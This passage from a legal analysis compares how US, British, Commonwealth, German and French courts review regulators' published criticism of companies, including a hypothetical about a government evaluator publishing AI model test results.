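The main exception concerned a public database of injuries connected with consumer products. In 2008, Congress told the CPSC to create it. Doctors, consumers and local officials can send in reports, and a manufacturer can object that a report is materially inaccurate. These reports follow a separate procedure because Congress exempted them from the notice rules in section 6(b).

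In September 2011 a local agency reported that a one-month-old boy had died in an Ergobaby carrier while his mother picked strawberries. It called the cause undetermined but also described the death as "sudden infant death from the infant carrier". The manufacturer objected. The Commission agreed that the report was inaccurate and rewrote it to suggest that the baby might have been rebreathing hot air. After the manufacturer objected again, the Commission removed that theory and said only that the baby had been in the carrier, had stopped breathing and had died of an undetermined cause. The manufacturer sued to stop the Commission from publishing this version.

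During the case, the Commission disclosed fire department records showing that rescuers had found an object in the baby's airway. The Commission's reviewer agreed that choking caused the injury, but suggested that the carrier might have hidden the baby's distress from his mother. The Commission removed one word from the product's name and decided to publish the rest.

In *Company Doe v. Tenenbaum* (2012), a federal district judge in Maryland ruled that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could not lawfully publish a report about a death involving a baby carrier. The judge found that the evidence did not connect the death with the carrier and called the reviewer's theory speculation. The Commission had rejected other reports when the product was not the source of the problem, including one that blamed a stove for a gas leak from a loose pipe. It never explained why it was treating the carrier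 differently. Although every sentence in the report was true, a parent reading it would think that the carrier had played a part in the death.

The judge rejected the Commission's argument that posting the report was not final agency action. The company had submitted evidence and carried a burden of proof, and the Commission had made a formal determination. That determination settled both the company's statutory right to keep a materially inaccurate report off the database and the Commission's duty to publish. The judge distinguished the second-hand smoke report, which was general research, from this one, which contained an accusation against a particular product.

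Under this reasoning, a legislature that makes the procedure fairer by giving companies a formal right to contest a finding may also make the finding reviewable. The extra burden may be small, since the Commission had published nearly 9,000 reports and this was apparently the first challenge in court. But the decision came from a single trial judge and does not bind other judges. The Commission dropped its appeal, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Appeals Court Hears Argument Regarding Sealing of 'Company Doe' Challenge* (2013), so no higher court ruled on the finality question.

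The company won, but the matter still became public. The trial judge had let it sue as "Company Doe" and had sealed most of the file. Public Citizen and two other consumer groups appealed the secrecy, and the Fourth Circuit ruled for them in *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014). According to Public Citizen, the appeals court held that the First Amendment required the company to litigate in the open, and the trial court then unsealed the whole record and put Ergobaby's name on the case. The unsealed opinion quotes every version of the report that the company had fought to suppress.

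### Constitutional claims

A company that cannot get review under the APA may still bring a constitutional claim, which does not depend on the Act's definition of agency action. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid governments to take life, liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and some kind of hearing. Two Supreme Court cases from Louisiana show when an investigating body owes the people it names more than a chance to comment.

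In Hannah v. Larche (1960), the US Commission on Civil Rights planned hearings on complaints that voting registrars had discriminated against Black citizens. It would not tell the registrars who had accused them or let them cross-examine witnesses. The Supreme Court allowed this because the commission gathered facts and made recommendations, but did not decide anyone's guilt or liability. The Court thought it was conjecture that witnesses would face public scorn or lose their jobs.

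Jenkins v. McKeithen (1969) concerned a Louisiana commission that investigated crime in labour relations. Like the civil rights commission, it could not convict anyone, but it had to announce whether there was probable cause to believe crimes had occurred. A union member alleged that the state was using it to brand people as criminals without a trial. The Court let the suit continue. The leading opinion, for three justices, reasoned that a body with this accusatory role must let the accused cross-examine witnesses and, within limits, present evidence. An evaluator that reports test results looks more like the civil rights commission, while one that announces that a named executive committed fraud is much closer to the Louisiana commission.

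Damage to reputation alone does not support a due process claim. The person must also have lost a legal right or a more tangible interest, a requirement lawyers call "stigma plus". In Paul v. Davis (1976), police chiefs in Louisville, Kentucky, had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included the photograph of a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that the flyer did not deprive him of liberty or property, because it had damaged only his reputation.

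It is unclear whether lost sales can count as the "plus". In 1980 the retailer Sears lost twice in court over leaks from a discrimination investigation, partly because it had not shown a fall in sales or other tangible harm. But in *Industrial Safety* the D.C. Circuit gave little weight to predicted losses. It accepted that the respirator certificates were property but held that the guide had not taken them away.

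Companies have a better case if officials use threats. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this informal censorship violated the Constitution.

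The Supreme Court applied the same principle in NRA v. Vullo (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights, and had offered one insurer leniency for unrelated violations if it complied. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise an organisation and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not coerce them in order to suppress the organisation's speech. The rule protects speech, so a company has no such claim merely because an official threatened its customers over a faulty product.

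Finally, a company can argue that the agency had no power to publish at all, but the Supreme Court narrowed this option in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, a suit brought outside the ordinary review statutes now succeeds only if the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition. Yadin observes that OSHA and the FDA lack clear authority for their online notices, but this would probably not be enough, because a statute that does not mention press releases does not prohibit them.

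### Damages

The APA does not provide for money damages, so a company that wants compensation usually has to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the United States liable for some wrongs its employees commit at work. When the Act applies, the United States replaces the employee as defendant, so the company cannot sue the official. A libel or slander claim against the government then fails because the Act excludes such claims.

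Courts also apply the exclusion when a plaintiff gives the claim another name. In Doe v. United States (2000), a US attorney's office in Texas posted news releases that falsely announced criminal charges against several people, who sued for invasion of privacy and emotional distress. The judge dismissed those claims because they arose from the alleged libel.

Claims of careless testing face a different obstacle, the Act's exemption for "discretionary functions", which broadly means decisions that require officials to make policy judgements. After an anonymous caller claimed that someone had put cyanide in Chilean grapes, an FDA laboratory wrongly reported finding it. The agency stopped imports and told shops to remove Chilean fruit. The growers sought $210 million, but in 1995 an appeals court held that the exemption protected the FDA. The judges feared that the risk of enormous liability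 would make officials hesitate in the next emergency.

Officials have also had personal immunity. The reason given in *Hearst Radio* is that the public needs officials to act independently and without fear of being sued, even if some malicious acts go unpunished. In 1974 a New Jersey judge applied this immunity when health-food makers sought $500 million from the FDA for calling people in their trade "quacks" and "faddists".

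Officials who violate the Constitution have less protection, but they can avoid damages if the law was not clearly established at the time. In 2025 a federal appeals court gave the New York regulator in the NRA case immunity on that ground.

A company can still ask Congress for money, as the cranberry growers did. Fruit canners tried this after officials announced in 1969 that cyclamates, which are artificial sweeteners, caused cancer in rats. The Senate passed a bill for their relief, and a hearing officer recommended $6 million, partly because of the publicity. In 1986 the federal claims court declined to award it because the officials' conclusions had been reasonable given the data they had.

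### One report under three designs

Suppose Congress creates an evaluator within the executive branch that can test AI models and publish the results but has no authority over developers. The evaluator reports that one company's model helped testers plan a cyberattack in 12 of 50 attempts. The company replies that the testers had switched off a filter that customers cannot remove.

If the report binds nobody, the company will probably lose before any judge considers the filter. The report is complete but has no legal consequences, since losing customers is a practical harm rather than a legal consequence. The company's best argument is that the evaluator knew the test was unfair and published the report to punish the company, which might make the report a sanction under *Industrial Safety*. An honest dispute over how to test a model would not be enough.

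Congress could better protect the evaluator's report from court review by barring litigants from using it in damages suits, since the D.C. Circuit relied partly on such a bar in *Joshi*. But people injured by the model would then lose useful evidence.

Now suppose that a statute forbids federal agencies to buy any model that receives an adverse report. The report, based on the same 12 attempts, would then determine whether the company may compete for government work. That is a legal consequence, much like the one in Bennett, so a court could probably review the report. The judge would ask whether the evaluator had followed its procedures, considered the company's evidence about the filter and explained its conclusion. The company might also have a due process claim, because it would have lost both reputation and eligibility for contracts.

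A court might review an agency's public statements even if the agency hasn't issued a formal ban. In 1992 the FDA told Den-Mat, the maker of a tooth-whitening gel, that it would recommend that federal agencies not give the company contracts for the product. It also repeated to the press that such products were illegal. A Maryland judge refused to dismiss Den-Mat's suit and was troubled that the FDA seemed to be using publicity to enforce a decision it called tentative. The Administrative Conference of the United States found no evidence that Den-Mat eventually won.

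In the last version there is no ban, but officials from the evaluator phone the company's customers. They say that any bank still using the model can expect a difficult inspection, and that they have already spoken to the banking regulator. The evaluator cannot inspect banks, but its calls still go beyond persuasion, just as the Rhode Island commission's actions did although it could not prosecute. If the officials are retaliating against the company for public criticism, the company has a strong First Amendment claim. If they only want banks to stop using an unsafe product, the claim is weaker and depends on whether supplying the model counts as protected speech.

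The company could also argue that the pressure was a sanction. The D.C. Circuit has suggested that review may be proper when an agency uses publicity to pressure one party into harming another. A judge who agreed could forbid further threats but leave the report online, since publishing the test results did not coerce anyone.

### Cortez's proposal

Nathan Cortez thinks courts have left agencies too free to use publicity. In an article for ACUS, Cortez argues that agencies now have more reason to use it because their budgets are flat or shrinking, and that it does more damage because financial markets react at once, even to an investigation that has found nothing. Cortez wants agencies to publish standards for themselves, Congress to declare that publicity used as a sanction is final agency action, and courts to review it for abuse of discretion. In return, Congress would give agencies stronger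 formal powers where they need them.

A 1991 law review note, *Federal Agency Publications*, similarly argues that a manufacturer harmed by an official product ranking deserves a hearing in court. *The Privilege of Persuasion* (Clarke, 2023) extends the criticism to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's pandemic advice, which bound nobody but left objectors with almost no recourse.

Cortez's rule would probably not have changed most of the cases above. The NTSB was explaining crashes, not punishing anyone, and the respirator makers had no evidence that the EPA wanted to hurt them. Trudeau alleged punishment, but the D.C. Circuit found the press release accurate. The rule would help most in cases like Den-Mat's, where an agency with formal powers uses the press to avoid the hearings and evidence that those powers require.

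It is harder to apply to regulators that can only publish, because they usually hope that a critical report will make a company change. If that hope is enough to make a report punitive, almost every critical report becomes reviewable. If a company must instead prove spite, it will need officials' emails and testimony, and few companies will succeed. Cortez's offer of stronger powers does not solve this, because a regulator that accepted them would no longer be limited to publishing.

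There is still a good case for some review. Abuse of discretion is a lenient standard, but review under it in the baby carrier case showed that the agency had shifted its rationale and had not explained why it departed from earlier decisions. An agency that expects such review has a reason to keep better records and answer objections properly.

The main argument against review is delay. The baby carrier case, for example, took more than nine months. Large companies could also sue over every unfavourable report, which would add to the pressure on small agencies to publish vague warnings. A legislature could reduce these risks by allowing review only after publication and limiting it to factual errors and unfair procedure.

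Even if a court reviewed a published finding, it would still have to decide what to order. In 1989 a New York judge ruled that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had broken its own statute by issuing a press release about clown dolls that it considered a choking hazard. The judge refused to order a retraction, partly because the release contained no misstatements and partly because more publicity would further damage the dolls' reputation.

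## When British and Commonwealth courts stop or quash a report

Judges in England and Wales can review a public body's report even if it changes nobody's legal rights. Judicial review there grew out of the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, rather than a statutory list of reviewable actions like the one in the American Administrative Procedure Act. It covers how a public body uses its powers, including its power to publish. Courts in Australia and New Zealand inherited this approach. Yatish Joshi's challenge to the US crash report failed because the report had no legal consequences. He would not have lost on that ground in London, but he might still have lost because the investigators had considered his engineers' evidence before rejecting it.

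A criticised company therefore gets a hearing more easily than in the United States, but it rarely persuades a judge to hold a report back.

### The duty of fairness

The modern law began with Re Pergamon Press (1971), a case about Robert Maxwell's publishing business. In 1969 the Board of Trade, the ministry then responsible for company law, had appointed inspectors to investigate the company. Its directors refused to answer questions unless the inspectors first promised them safeguards like those of a trial, such as the chance to read what hostile witnesses had said. The Court of Appeal held that the directors could not insist on this, but that the inspectors had to act fairly even though they could only report, because a damaging report could ruin a career or lead to a lawsuit. Lord Denning wrote that inspectors must give anyone they meant to criticise "a fair opportunity for correcting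 or contradicting what is said against him", though an outline of the allegation would usually be enough.

In *Taveta Investments Ltd v FRC*, the High Court judge Nicklin (2018) reviewed the cases that followed. They extend the duty to every kind of inquiry and protect companies as well as people. The investigator must give enough detail and time for a proper answer before reaching a firm view, but need not reveal who made the allegation. An investigator who has already put a criticism to a witness during questioning does not have to show the witness draft conclusions as well, so Maxwellisation often goes further than the law requires.

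The next major case followed the crash of an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in November 1979, which killed all 257 people on board. Peter Mahon, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the airline had changed the route in the aircraft's computer without telling the crew. He also accused managers of conspiring to hide the mistake, called their evidence "an orchestrated litany of lies" and ordered the airline to pay part of the inquiry's costs.

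The airline objected that Mahon had never put the alleged conspiracy to the people accused of it. In Mahon v. Air New Zealand (1984), the Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, agreed and upheld a decision cancelling the costs order. It ruled that a finding must rest on some evidence that logically supports it, and that anyone the finding would damage must have enough warning to offer evidence against it. The managers had to show only that their evidence might have changed Mahon's mind, not that it would have. The first rule goes beyond a right of reply, because a court has to look at the evidence behind the report to apply it. The judges did not overturn Mahon's account of the crash itself.

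### When there is nothing to quash

The courts could cancel Mahon's costs order, but many reports contain no order. In 1990 Queensland's Criminal Justice Commission reported to the state parliament on the introduction of poker machines and recommended keeping the Ainsworth companies, which made the machines, out of the state's industry. It had never asked the companies for their side. The Queensland courts dismissed the companies' suit because the report had no legal effect. In Ainsworth v. Criminal Justice Commission (1992), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, disagreed and held that the Commission owed the companies a duty of fairness because its report could damage their business reputation.

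The companies also wanted the court to quash the report. The judges refused, because a quashing order removes the legal effect of a decision and this report had none. No minister had to follow it, and no statute made it a step towards refusing a licence. The judges also could not order the Commission to start again, since it had no duty to investigate the companies. They instead made a declaration, a formal statement that the Commission had failed to act fairly.

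A declaration does not withdraw the report, but the company can show the declaration to any official or customer who relies on the criticism. A report's lack of legal effect usually ends an American case at the start, but in the Australian case it only limited the remedy the court could grant.

By statute, Victoria's anti-corruption commission, IBAC, had to give people it intended to criticise in a report a reasonable opportunity to respond to the "adverse material". In AB v. IBAC (2024), a person the courts called AB had seen the draft report but wanted the transcripts and documents behind it. Victoria's Court of Appeal had read "adverse material" as covering only the critical comments themselves. The High Court of Australia held that it meant the evidence behind those comments, so the commission could not send out a bare accusation and ask for a response. AB still lost, because the commission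 could withhold the transcripts and documents as long as it conveyed the substance of the evidence, which the draft had done.

### The advertising cases

Most companies would rather stop a report than win a declaration about it later. In an ordinary English lawsuit, a claimant seeking an interim injunction must show a serious issue to try. The judge then considers whether money could compensate either side for its loss and, if not, which course would do less harm. A company might do well on that test, because a court that later finds a report unlawful does not award damages for the harm to the company's reputation.

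The Human Rights Act 1998 sets a higher bar when an order would restrict freedom of expression before trial. The claimant must be likely to win at trial, which usually means more likely than not. Reports by public bodies are protected even more strongly, and judges have variously required "pressing grounds", "the most compelling reasons" or "exceptional circumstances" to stop one.

This higher standard comes from a 1992 dispute over an advertisement. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the British advertising industry set up to apply its code, was about to publish a ruling against the Vernons Organisation. Vernons had permission to seek judicial review and asked for an injunction blocking publication until the court decided the case. Mr Justice Laws refused. He started from libel law, where judges since 1891 had almost never stopped a newspaper from printing something it was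 prepared to defend at trial. He saw no reason to give less freedom to a public body with a duty to state its opinion. Vernons could tell people it was challenging the ruling, and if it won it would have ample means to correct the record.

In 1997 one judge disagreed and granted the insurer Direct Line an injunction against the ASA over a press advertisement. Marketing Week's *Direct Line blocks ASA in High Court* reports that the ASA had never before failed to overturn such an order. The judge did not find the comparison with libel "enormously helpful". The law firm Swan Turton's *Injuncting the regulators* reports that later judges declined to follow him.

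One of those later cases concerned Debt Free Direct, which sold arrangements for paying off personal debts. In 2007 the ASA upheld a complaint about its television commercial. According to the ASA's *Annual Report 2007*, advertisements in this market did not make the real costs and benefits clear. The company said the ruling implied deception and would damage its business. It obtained an injunction that lasted a few days, until both sides could argue the matter in court.

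At that hearing Mr Justice Sullivan ended the injunction, refused permission for judicial review and ordered the company to pay £16,876.53 in costs. He saw little difference between its complaint and that of any other business facing an adverse report. He suggested that a judge might intervene given persuasive evidence that the regulator was pursuing a vendetta and wanted to inflict damage. He also called the lawsuit a "blatant attempt to sidestep the complaints procedure", because the company could have asked for an independent review of the ruling.

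### Taveta and the doubts about the rule

In 2018 Nicklin applied this rule but doubted it was right. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, had investigated the accountancy firm PwC's audit of BHS, a department store chain that later collapsed. PwC and its partner Stephen Denison admitted misconduct. After a discount for settling early, PwC and Denison were fined £6.5 million and £325,000 respectively, and Denison accepted a 15-year ban from audit work. The FRC planned to publish the settlement with a 38-page statement of facts that all three had agreed.

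The statement also described the conduct of managers at Taveta, the group that had owned BHS until 2015. The FRC did not regulate Taveta and could not fine it, so it could harm Taveta only by publishing. The FRC sent Taveta the documents on Friday 8 June, gave it until the following Tuesday afternoon to point out factual errors, and intended to publish on the Wednesday morning. Taveta asked the court to block only the passages that criticised its managers.

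The FRC at first denied that there was any such criticism. It offered a disclaimer that the documents made no findings against anyone except PwC and Denison. Nicklin read the text as an ordinary reader would and found implied criticism that could seriously defame the managers. He doubted that the disclaimer cured this. He also rejected the FRC's argument that it owed fairness only to those it was investigating. He suspected that it had given Taveta notice to protect itself from complaints and did not really intend to consider Taveta's answer.

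Under the Human Rights Act test alone, Nicklin would have granted the injunction. The FRC could have met Taveta's objections with limited changes, which PwC did not oppose. But the earlier cases required something exceptional, and Taveta alleged an ordinary legal error and did not allege bad faith. Nicklin felt bound to refuse, although he had "serious reservations" about the rule. Judges had been unwilling to stop a libel before trial partly because a jury would decide what the words meant. Parliament had since removed the right to a jury in libel cases, and judicial review had never used juries.

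Nicklin was also less confident than Laws that a company could repair the damage afterwards. He thought a judgment that a report was unlawful would get far less publicity than the report, and would probably not settle whether the criticism was true. The correction of the Cost of Living Council's telegrams got little notice, which supports his point about publicity.

He ended by warning the FRC that publishing the text unchanged could weaken its defence to a libel claim. A public body that publishes a defamatory report usually has a defence, but can lose it if it does not believe what it has published. The FRC had told the court that it did not mean to criticise Taveta's managers, so it would have trouble claiming that it believed the criticism.

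### The unnamed school

The Court of Appeal considered these doubts in 2020 and did not share them. The case concerned Ofsted, which inspects schools in England. In October 2019 its inspectors began a short visit to a state secondary school in the north of England and turned it into a full inspection after the first day because they were worried about pupils' safety. They graded the teaching good but the school as a whole inadequate. They reported that a large minority of pupils did not feel safe and that staff did not always challenge racist and homophobic language. The governors said the inspectors had no reliable evidence for these conclusions and had followed an unfair procedure.

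In *R (on the application of the Governing Body of X) v Ofsted* (Lindblom, 2020), the court ruled against the school. Parliament had told Ofsted to inspect schools and report so that parents, pupils and local people would learn the results without delay. An injunction would keep that information from the people the law meant to help, so the reasons for one had to be "nothing less than compelling". The strength of the school's legal case was one factor, but a strong case would not have been enough by itself. The court also found the case too weak to proceed to a full hearing.

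The school argued that the report would drive away staff and families. Lindblom replied that the greater the possible damage to the school's reputation, the greater the public interest in parents hearing of the concerns quickly. The school could send parents its own criticisms of the report and tell them what it had done about the problems.

This reply assumes that the inspectors may well be right. If a finding is wrong, publishing it early does more harm the more serious it is, and at the interim stage the judge doesn't yet know whether it is wrong. The court in effect chose to risk an undeserved loss for the school rather than risk leaving children in an unsafe one. That choice is easier to defend when the report is about school safety than when it is about an advertisement or old accounts.

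Even a failed application can delay a report. A judge refused the school an injunction on 23 January 2020, but another judge barred publication the next day while the school appealed, and the Court of Appeal did not rule until 7 May.

Lindblom also discussed a rare case, from 2016, in which a judge stopped publication. Ofsted had inspected a school with an Islamic ethos that separated boys from girls, and planned to publish a highly critical report on the last day before the summer holiday. Earlier Ofsted reports had accepted the separation. There was clear evidence that the inspectors had behaved antagonistically, and there was a risk of wider community tension. The school also could not easily have told parents over the holiday that it was challenging the report. Ofsted won the main argument in 2017, when the Court of Appeal held that the separation was unlawful sex discrimination.

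Landmark Chambers' *Injunctions to restrain publication* lists another temporary order against Ofsted, from 2013. In both cases, the order held back the regulator's criticism, but the regulator later won in court.

### Durand Academy and complaint procedures

An earlier Ofsted case shows how long a dispute over procedure can last. Inspectors visited Durand Academy, a school in south London with a boarding site in Sussex, at the end of 2016. In January 2017 Ofsted sent the school a draft report grading it inadequate and gave it five working days to comment. The school sent back 31 pages disputing every judgement. Ofsted answered in 26 pages, made minor changes and confirmed that the school needed "special measures", the most serious category. On 8 February a judge issued an injunction against publication.

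The trust that ran the school challenged Ofsted's complaints policy. After a report came out, most schools could ask an official who had not taken part in the inspection to reconsider its conclusions, but schools in the worst categories could complain only about the inspectors' conduct or the process. Ofsted defended the difference by saying that senior staff had already checked the judgements on those schools with extra care. The High Court judge thought this amounted to saying that Ofsted's methods were too good to question, and quashed the report.

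The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in December 2018. Hamblen (2018), in *Ofsted v Durand Academy*, said the judge should have considered the whole process, not just the complaints policy. The headteacher had met the lead inspector regularly during the visit, and the school could challenge any conclusion in the draft. Inspectors from outside the original team reviewed the evidence and the school's comments before a regional director approved the result. The worst-rated schools had fewer rights after publication but more before it, and fairness did not require all schools to be treated identically.

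A regulator therefore need not offer an appeal on the merits if it gives the company a real chance to dispute the draft and has someone other than the original investigators consider the reply. It would be wise to put those checks in writing, since Hamblen thought Ofsted should have set out its minimum checks in its complaints policy, where schools could read them.

The appeal removed the reason for quashing the report but did not show that the report was right. Neither court decided the trust's further argument that Ofsted's conclusions were irrational. English courts sometimes accept such arguments. In 2016 a judge held that an Ofsted inspector had reached an irrational conclusion about a nursery by ignoring its history and previous reports.

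Ofsted won in the Court of Appeal more than 22 months after the injunction, but the court left the question of publication for further argument. By then the government had ended the trust's funding agreement and another trust was running a school on the site, so the report was of little use to parents of Durand's pupils.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's plan

Politicians can restrict naming that the courts would allow. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British financial firms and can fine them, but it normally says nothing about an investigation until it has finished. In February 2024 it proposed naming firms at the start of an investigation whenever it judged this to be in the public interest. A firm would have had 24 hours' notice, according to *House of Lords committee tells FCA not to proceed* (Jones, 2025).

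Under this plan the FCA would have named firms before it had found anything against them, whereas the ASA and Ofsted had at least reached a conclusion before they tried to publish. Financial firms objected that an announcement could irreparably damage a business that turned out to be innocent, and that the policy would make London less competitive. The second objection concerns the industry's interests, but the first has some support from evidence in the United States, where the Justice Department never acted on most of the pollution cases that the Environmental Protection Agency announced in 1971.

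The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee took up the complaints. Freshfields' *FCA publicity consultation* says that the committee asked the FCA in April 2024 to pause while the committee investigated, and that the FCA ignored the request. The FCA proposed a softer version in November. The committee published its report, *Naming and shaming: how not to regulate*, in February 2025, and its members called the consultation an "abject failure", according to Insurance Age's *Lords Committee 'unconvinced' on FCA name and shame proposal*. UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way* (2025) says that they still thought the FCA had not made a convincing case for changing powers that already let it announce some investigations. They told the FCA to drop the plan if it could not balance consumer protection against the risks to firms and markets.

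The FCA dropped the public interest test in March 2025. The Enforcement Guide it issued on 3 June keeps the old rule, under which the FCA does not normally announce an investigation but may do so in exceptional circumstances. According to the law firm Clyde & Co (2025), the FCA can also confirm an investigation that the firm under investigation or a public body has already made public, and it can describe one without naming the firm if this would educate people or encourage others to comply.

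The Claims Protection Agency, a company that signed up motorists who might be owed compensation for mis-sold car loans and referred them to law firms, soon tested the rule. The FCA was investigating its advertising and sales tactics. The regulator first planned to announce the investigation without naming the company, then decided to name it to protect consumers. Lewis Silkin's *High Court dismisses challenge to FCA's decision to name firm in investigation* (2025) notes that the FCA gave the company only 24 hours' notice, the same as it had planned for the anonymous announcement. According to A&O Shearman's *Naming and shaming*, the staff on the case did not initially recommend naming the company, and changed their position after more senior people intervened.

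The company accepted that an anonymous announcement could be lawful but argued that naming it was unreasonable. The High Court held that the decision to name it was within the range open to a reasonable regulator. Medvinskaia, Samuels and Sheridan (2026) recount in *R (Claims Protection Agency Limited) v The Financial Conduct Authority* that the FCA named the company on 2 January 2026, after the company's appeals had run out. The announcement told customers that the FCA was examining whether the company had pressed them to sign up and whether it had told them they could claim for free. The FCA had not yet decided whether the company had done anything wrong.

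## Limits on official naming in continental Europe and Japan

An American company that challenges a critical official report in court usually loses because the report leaves its legal rights unchanged. In Germany and at the European Court of Human Rights, judges ask whether naming somebody interferes with a right and, if so, whether the state can justify it. The main test is proportionality, which requires that the publication serve a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, and do no more harm than the aim requires or the public benefit justifies. French and Japanese courts use other tests, but they too consider an official statement's practical effect on a business.

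### Germany's wine list

In 1985 the West German government learned that some wine on sale contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The federal health ministry published a list of the wines in which tests had found it, with the names of the bottlers. Two of the listed companies sued over lost sales and damaged reputations. They lost in the administrative courts, and the Federal Constitutional Court then rejected their complaints in its *Order of the First Senate of 26 June 2002*.

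The companies relied mainly on Article 12 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protects the freedom to carry on an occupation or business. The judges said this freedom does not guarantee a company its sales or entitle it to be described only as it would like. They reasoned that markets work better when buyers are well informed, and that the state may supply facts that sellers leave out. Accurate official information therefore did not interfere with this freedom, as long as the government met certain conditions.

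The publishing body had to be carrying out a public task and acting within its own powers. The information had to be accurate, neutral in tone and no broader than necessary. If officials were still unsure of the facts, they had to investigate as carefully as the circumstances allowed, hear the companies where appropriate, and tell the public what remained uncertain. They had to stop spreading any statement that turned out to be false.

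The Federal Constitutional Court also ruled that the state may not avoid the legal requirements for a formal measure, such as a sales ban, by using publicity instead. Cortez has the same concern about American agencies, and this rule would have helped Den-Mat, the maker of tooth-whitening gel.

The wine list met all these conditions. Nobody disputed the test results, and the list carried a notice that the same bottler might also be selling clean wine under the same name. The list also gave honest sellers help that American cranberry growers did not get in 1959. The German wine market had largely collapsed, and buyers now had some reason to trust the bottles that were not on the list.

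### Germany's food inspections

Sixteen years later the same court took a stricter view. A law in force since September 2012 required food authorities to name a business if they had good grounds to suspect that its food exceeded a legal limit, or that it had committed some other significant or repeated violation and could expect a fine of at least €350. They had to do this even if the food was not dangerous. Legislators made publication mandatory because they thought officials had been too lenient in earlier food scandals.

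The authorities put the names online. In the first half of 2013, higher administrative courts in five German states objected that the law set no time limit on publication, and the states stopped enforcing it. The government of Lower Saxony asked the Constitutional Court to strike the law down.

The *Order of the First Senate of 21 March 2018* held that official information amounts to an interference with Article 12 at least when it targets the market position of particular companies by influencing what consumers buy. Legislators intended the food law to have this effect. They wanted customers to be able to avoid offenders and the threat of lost custom to deter others.

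This is hard to reconcile with the 2002 decision, because the wine list also named particular bottlers and was meant to influence buyers. The difference may be that the government published the wine list to calm a crisis, whereas publicity under the food law was a way to enforce rules. If so, a publication-only regulator looks more like the food authorities, because it publishes partly to make companies improve, and it would have to justify its reports as interferences.

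The Federal Constitutional Court then tested the food law for proportionality. It accepted the law's two aims, informing consumers and encouraging businesses to obey the rules. Publication could serve those aims only if the information was correct and not misleading, so the authority also had to say whether and when the business had fixed the problem.

Officials could publish a suspicion before the courts had finally confirmed it, because appeals might take years and the news would be useless by then. But they first had to investigate the facts fully and document them. If the suspicion rested on samples, at least two independent tests had to support it. These requirements come closer to a standard of proof than section 6(b) does in the United States.

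The judges also considered a milder alternative, letting companies announce their own violations. They rejected it because consumers might get an incomplete account.

Finally, the judges weighed the harm of publicity against its benefit. They acknowledged that publicity could force a business to close, but held that the business had brought this on itself by breaking the law. Consumers' interest in knowing could therefore outweigh that harm even without a health risk, as long as officials published only violations serious enough to justify the possible damage.

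The law failed only because it set no time limit on publication. As a violation ages, it becomes weaker evidence of the kitchen's current state, while the harm to the business grows as more people read about it. The judges required the legislature to set a limit in the statute rather than leave it to officials. Copies might survive in search engines, but readers could see that they were no longer current official information. The law stayed in force until 30 April 2019 to give the legislature time to amend it.

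The amending bill required authorities to remove entries after six months. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2019), wanted twelve. It noted that the 2017 scandal over eggs contaminated with the insecticide fipronil was still having effects. Neither section 6(b) nor Recommendation 73-1 sets any such period.

German authorities must also publish promptly. According to the law firm GvW Graf von Westphalen, which represented the company concerned, the Constitutional Court later ruled against publishing inspection results that had been delayed for 14 months. The court still regarded timely publication as permissible and necessary, and said that what counts as prompt depends on the case. The requirement could reward companies for stalling, unless judges exclude the time spent on objections and lawsuits.

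Neither order dealt with compensation, which Rossi lists among the issues that unlawful official warnings raise. Article 34 of the Basic Law makes the state liable when an official breaches a duty owed to someone else, so a company harmed by a careless warning may have a claim.

### France after March 2016

French law used to resemble American law on this point. Nobody could challenge an official statement that had no legal effect, according to a press release from the Conseil d'État (2016), France's highest administrative court. The court changed this in two cases on 21 March 2016.

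The Fairvesta group sold property investments in France through estate agents and financial advisers. In 2011 and 2012 the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), which regulates French financial markets, posted three warnings about the group. The AMF told savers that people were marketing the products very actively, sometimes without a balanced account of the risk of losing money, and that Fairvesta was not authorised to provide investment services in France. Fairvesta asked the court to annul the warnings, overturn the AMF's refusal to correct them and award it €15 million.

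In decision *N° 368082* (2016), the judges rejected the AMF's argument that its warnings could not be challenged. They held that a company with a direct and certain interest can challenge a regulator's opinion, recommendation, warning or position if the statement is likely to have notable effects, especially economic ones, or is meant to influence people's behaviour significantly. The warnings about Fairvesta's investments met both conditions. Fairvesta had serious evidence that sales had fallen sharply after the warnings, and the AMF had issued them to make investors more careful.

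Fairvesta still lost. The AMF had the power to warn about any investment offered to the public, and the judges found none of the inaccuracies that Fairvesta alleged. They checked the AMF's decision on how strongly to warn only for a "manifest error", which left it wide discretion. Because the warnings were lawful, the claim for €15 million failed too.

The other case concerned pay television. The French competition authority had let Canal Plus take over a rival on several conditions. One of them, as the authority interpreted it, kept Canal Plus from buying exclusive rights to show channels on the cable company Numericable's network. After Numericable bought the telephone company SFR, the authority announced in March 2015 that this restriction no longer served a purpose. Numericable sued, and in decision *N° 390023* (2016) the judges let the case proceed because the announcement exposed the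 company to new competition on its own network.

Here the judges looked more closely. They checked that Numericable had been able to comment, which it had done in writing and at a meeting, and then fully examined the authority's reasoning. They agreed with the authority and dismissed the case. The difference in scrutiny is sensible because a judge can tell from documents whether two networks have merged, while how strongly to warn savers is more a matter of judgement.

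Many companies that American courts turn away would pass the French test, because a company can go to court in France over a purely practical loss. Such a loss was not enough for Yatish Joshi in Washington.

A notable effect or an intention to change behaviour is enough to meet the test, and most reports by a publication-only regulator would have one or the other. Unlike Cortez's proposal, the test does not require proof that an agency meant to punish.

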